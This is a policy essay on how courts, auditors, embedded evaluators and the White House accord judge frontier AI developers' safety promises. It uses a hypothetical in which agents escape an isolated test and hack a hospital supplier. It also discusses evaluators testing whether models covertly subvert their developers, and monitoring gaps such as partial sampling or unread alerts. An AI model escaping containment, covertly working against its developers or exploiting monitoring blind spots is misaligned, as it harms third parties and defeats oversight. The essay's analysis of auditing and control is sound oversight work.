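Suppose a developer publishes this sentence in its framework and on its website:

> We test dangerous models in isolated environments under constant monitoring.

On Friday evening agents escape from a test and break into a hospital supplier's computers. Nobody at the developer notices until Monday.

To determine whether the developer breached its framework, the attorney general would compare the sentence with the logs. The developer promised constant monitoring and didn't provide it, so its honest belief that the system was working would help only if the framework had promised "monitoring that we consider adequate". The developer could argue that "isolated" meant isolated by ordinary industry standards, not impossible to escape from.

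A deception claim treats this ambiguity differently. Under the Federal Trade Commission's policy, if reasonable consumers could take a statement in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. This has much the same effect as the contract rule that interprets ambiguous wording against its author. The policy would have favoured the Midas Project in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but only if ordinary customers paid any attention to the framework, and few people choose a coding model after reading its developer's rules on misalignment. SB 53's own ban on misleading statements is more lenient about ambiguity, because it excuses a statement that was both honest and reasonable.

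To win a public nuisance claim, the state must prove that the developer's conduct interfered substantially and unreasonably with a right that the public shares. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. The claim doesn't depend on what the developer's framework says, so vague wording is no defense, and a company that never published a framework could lose in the same way. But a single break-in at one supplier may look like a private injury, so the state has to show a wider danger. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the use of nuisance and product liability against a chatbot unusual.

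| | Breach of framework under SB 53 | Deception claim under California's Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the state prove? | The developer did not do what its framework required | The developer's statements were likely to mislead the public | The conduct interfered substantially and unreasonably with a public right |
| Does honest belief help? | Only if the duty depends on the developer's judgement | Not on liability, though it may reduce the penalty | Perhaps, if the developer had no reason to foresee the danger |
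| Does ambiguity help? | Yes, unless the court reads it against the author | Only a little, because a statement can mislead through one of its meanings | No |
| Does vague wording help? | Yes | Yes, if the statement makes no factual claim | No |
| What can a court order? | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Changes in conduct, repayment, and $2,500 per violation | Changes in conduct to end the nuisance |

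A developer could therefore protect itself fairly well against the claims in the first two columns by rewriting its promises, but it would have to make its testing safer to protect itself against a nuisance claim.

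## Does it help to let an outsider do the judging?

Courts usually judge an AI developer only after something has gone wrong. An outside auditor or evaluator could judge it sooner, ideally before it releases a model. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires yearly audits, California passed two laws about auditors, and the leading American developers promised to give outsiders access. How far these measures replace the developer's own judgement depends on what the outsider is allowed to do.

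If a red team gets past a model's safeguards in two hours, a week before release, an outsider with *access* can read its report. If she also has the *right to publish*, she can tell customers and regulators what the red team found. With the *power to certify*, she decides whether the safeguards pass, and the developer can't honestly claim her approval unless they do. She can keep the model off the market only if she has the *power to stop* its release.

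An outsider can have one of these powers without the others. The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed on could certify a declaration of artificial general intelligence, but couldn't open an inquiry. Boeing's authorised representatives had access and could approve parts of a design for the regulator, but Boeing paid them, and many felt under pressure. Who selects and pays an outsider may matter as much as the outsider's formal powers.

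### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, left some plants in this system and changed the rules for others:

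- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies re-checked a random selection of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited then cut their emissions modestly, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

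The auditors could only report on a plant, but the state regulator read their reports and could order a plant to close, so a truthful report could lead to a closure. An outsider with limited powers can therefore be enough if somebody else holds the rest and might use them.

The experiment can't show which of the changes produced the effect, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A legislature that copied only the fixed fee, for example, might see a much smaller effect.

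### What carries over to AI

Auditors of AI developers face almost the same conflict of interest, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can drop one that reports bad news, just as a dye factory can. Assigning auditors at random may also reduce unintentional bias, since experts' judgements tend to drift towards the side they think hired them.

The measurements carry over less well to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for particles and instruments to measure them, so a second reading could expose a false one. If two evaluators disagree about whether an AI model's safeguards are "sufficient", neither has necessarily lied. Re-checking works much better on records of whether the developer ran the test it promised, how long the red team took, and whether anyone monitored the agents over the weekend.

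AI also has far fewer companies to audit and far fewer auditors. A regulator can randomly assign many auditors among hundreds of plants, and no auditor depends much on any single plant. With half a dozen leading AI developers and perhaps as many capable evaluators, each evaluator will soon have worked with every developer. Random assignment would also give the same evaluators access to rival developers' secrets.

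### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law largely copies the framework duties in California's SB 53. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with those duties.

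The auditor must be competent, with experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. This rule addresses an early complaint. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had seen nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the Act doesn't prevent the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year, and Gujarat's auditors were under that same pressure. It's also unclear whether "financial interest" covers an auditor that earns far more from other work for the same client.

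The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can insist that she read them on its premises and take no copies. She has no right to publish, but the developer publishes her report within 30 days, with its own redactions, and the state also gets a redacted copy.

Suppose the framework contains the invented clause, and the minutes show that the executives discussed the red team's report for an hour before they approved the release. The auditor may think the decision was reckless, but she has to report that the developer complied with the clause, because the executives did judge the safeguards sufficient.

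Critics can fairly object that such audits check compliance with a framework that may itself be weak. This objection is partly answered by the audit's scope, which covers the Act's whole section on frameworks, including the same ban on misleading statements as in California's law. An outsider therefore helps judge what the developer says about its safeguards, but the developer still judges whether to rely on them.

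TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That will be true of vague frameworks, but each developer decides how vague its own framework is.

An annual audit will often come too late to affect a release, and the auditor couldn't block one. A bad report carries no automatic penalty, so the attorney general would have to sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Still, he would start with a signed list of the developer's deviations, which California's attorney general does not get under SB 53.

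### California regulates the auditors

California took the opposite approach and regulated auditors without requiring developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set up the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will also convene working groups on standards. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official digests of successive versions of the bill. An early version let approved organisations certify models. If a certified model injured somebody, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Neither provision appears in the digest of the final law.

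That presumption would have given developers some legal protection in return for submitting to an outside judge. But it would also have given them every reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Without the presumption, developers have less reason to seek an assessment at all.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it, or take on an audit if some other interest or relationship could reasonably be expected to impair her independence. That is broader than the Illinois rule about financial interests. The agency can investigate violations, remove auditors from the register and refer matters to the attorney general.

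The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, a supporter answered that business would not work without audited accounts. The Chamber has a point, since accountants audit against detailed rules that AI lacks. But the working groups under SB 813 are supposed to help develop such rules, and the register doesn't open until a year after their deadline.

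For now, the only judgement the two laws take away from developers is who counts as a qualified and independent auditor. Developers still decide whether to have an audit and what it should cover. This could change quickly if California adopted an audit requirement like the one in Illinois.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can follow a model's development, whereas earlier evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models from outside.

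Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more generous so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material.

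Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion, by testing four claims:

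1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo, an outside organisation, will judge specific claims that OpenAI relies on, and those claims can turn out to be false. It will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

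The weakest term bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that nobody reads the monitoring alerts at night. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't establish it from the logs, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

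Engineers may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, a colleague who has heard both will probably hesitate to volunteer bad news.

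In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are not getting the employee-level access Altman promised, because their access is limited to what each assessment needs. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. A developer can therefore assess its own compliance even with a promise to admit an outside judge, because it decides how much access is enough to keep that promise.

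### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
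- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, and the auditor checks whether they do it. If a company intends its monitoring system to review 5 percent of what its agents do, and the system does so, the control is operating as intended, even if 5 percent is far too little to detect an escape.

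The accord doesn't name a government auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies are to meet and develop standards themselves. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no new legal duty. But a company that ignored it while telling customers it complied could still face a deception claim.

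The board committee may turn out to be the most useful part. Directors serve the company, so they aren't fully outsiders, but a board can overrule its chief executive and delay a release, which no auditor in these arrangements can do. Regular reports would also make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a danger, and Delaware's courts can hold directors liable for consciously ignoring such warnings.

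| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider? | What does the outsider judge? | What does the developer still judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Whether the developer followed the law and its own framework | How much safety is enough |
| California's two laws | Developer, from auditors the state has approved or registered | Whatever the developer hires it to assess | Whether to have an audit at all |
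| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether to act on METR's findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Whether to act on Apollo's findings |
| White House accord | Developer | Whether controls operate as intended | What the controls should achieve |

None of these outsiders can stop a model. Amodei had called in June for an agency that could. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal: qualified third parties would run compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government body could block or withdraw a model. The tester and the body that decides would be separate, as they were in Gujarat.

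### Too few experts, and too close to their clients

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

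Part of the answer is that auditors don't have to read everything if the developer can't predict what they will read. Suppose a developer has falsified five safety records, and an evaluator checks a random fifth of all its records. The chance that she catches at least one is about

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or two in three. A small team can deter false records in this way. It is much less help with a danger that nobody at the company has recorded, because then there is nothing to sample. Finding those takes skilled people with time to design new tests, and they really are scarce. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* likewise concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluating and assessing AI.

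Trade secrets are a harder problem because the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs. For example, METR can't examine the architecture of Anthropic's models, yet a design that let a model reason without producing readable text would directly affect whether anyone could monitor it. Having evaluators read documents on the company's premises deals with leaks fairly well, but the public still sees only a redacted report and has to trust the evaluator about the rest.

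An outside evaluator is easier to trust if it doesn't depend on the developer. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and it runs a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator.

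Nonprofits that raise their own money don't need a fee from the developer, and Anthropic has discussed pilots on those terms. But they still depend on the developer for access, which it can withdraw. Donations also may not be enough to fund a profession that has to inspect every leading company each year.

A central fund like Gujarat's would address both problems. Illinois already has most of what it would need, because its Act makes large developers share the cost of administering the law. The legislature could add auditors' fees to those shared costs and let the agency assign the auditors. Developers would reasonably worry that the agency might choose someone incompetent, so they might be allowed to reject one or two auditors without giving a reason, as lawyers in American courts can with some jurors.

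### Rewriting the clause

The invented clause leaves the developer to judge its own safeguards, but the developer can hand that judgement to an outsider in steps. To estimate roughly what each step would cost, suppose that a new model will bring in an extra $10 million a day and that the red team has again beaten its safeguards in two hours.

> We will not deploy a model with High cyber capability unless we judge our safeguards sufficient.

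This costs the developer almost nothing except the freedom to lie. The executives can read the report, honestly discount it and release the model.

> We will not deploy a model with High cyber capability unless we judge our safeguards sufficient and have published our evidence and reasons.

If a red team succeeds, the developer has to explain that in public or risk a deception claim for leaving it out. Critics and future plaintiffs can use the explanation against the developer, which may also have to withhold some details that would help attackers, but it can still release the model.

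> We will not deploy a model with High cyber capability unless we judge our safeguards sufficient and an outside evaluator with full access has had 14 days to publish its opinion.

If the model is otherwise ready, the wait costs 14 × $10 million = $140 million. The developer also loses control of the publicity, since customers may read "these safeguards failed in two hours" before they can buy the product. But the developer still decides whether to release the model.

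> We will not deploy a model with High cyber capability until an outside red team has attacked its safeguards for 40 hours and failed to get past them.

Letting an outside red team judge replaces the executives' opinion with an objective standard, and the model fails it. The developer then has to improve the safeguards and pay for another attempt, while each day of delay costs $10 million. The developer may sometimes have to hold back a model that it rightly considers safe, perhaps because its other defenses would catch an attacker. But it can still avoid the obligation, because it decides which models count as High and can hire a mediocre red team.

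> We will not deploy any new model until an evaluator, whom a public agency assigns and pays from a common fund, certifies that the model lacks High cyber capability or that its safeguards have passed the 40-hour test.

Both ways out are gone, and the developer now pays for other people's mistakes as well as its own. If evaluators wrongly hold up one safe model in ten for 30 days, the average cost is

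0.1 × 30 × $10 million = $30 million

for each safe model. The developer could still amend the clause or drop it, and it remains free to test a dangerous model internally.

> No developer may deploy a new model, or use one extensively inside the company, without this certificate. The regulator may suspend either use at any time.

This version is a law, so the developer can no longer write the duty, judge it or abandon it, and an official can interrupt its research as well as its sales. The developer loses far more control than under any earlier version, but its competitors now have to wait for certificates too. A careful company might therefore lose fewer customers under this law than if it had been the only company to adopt the previous version.
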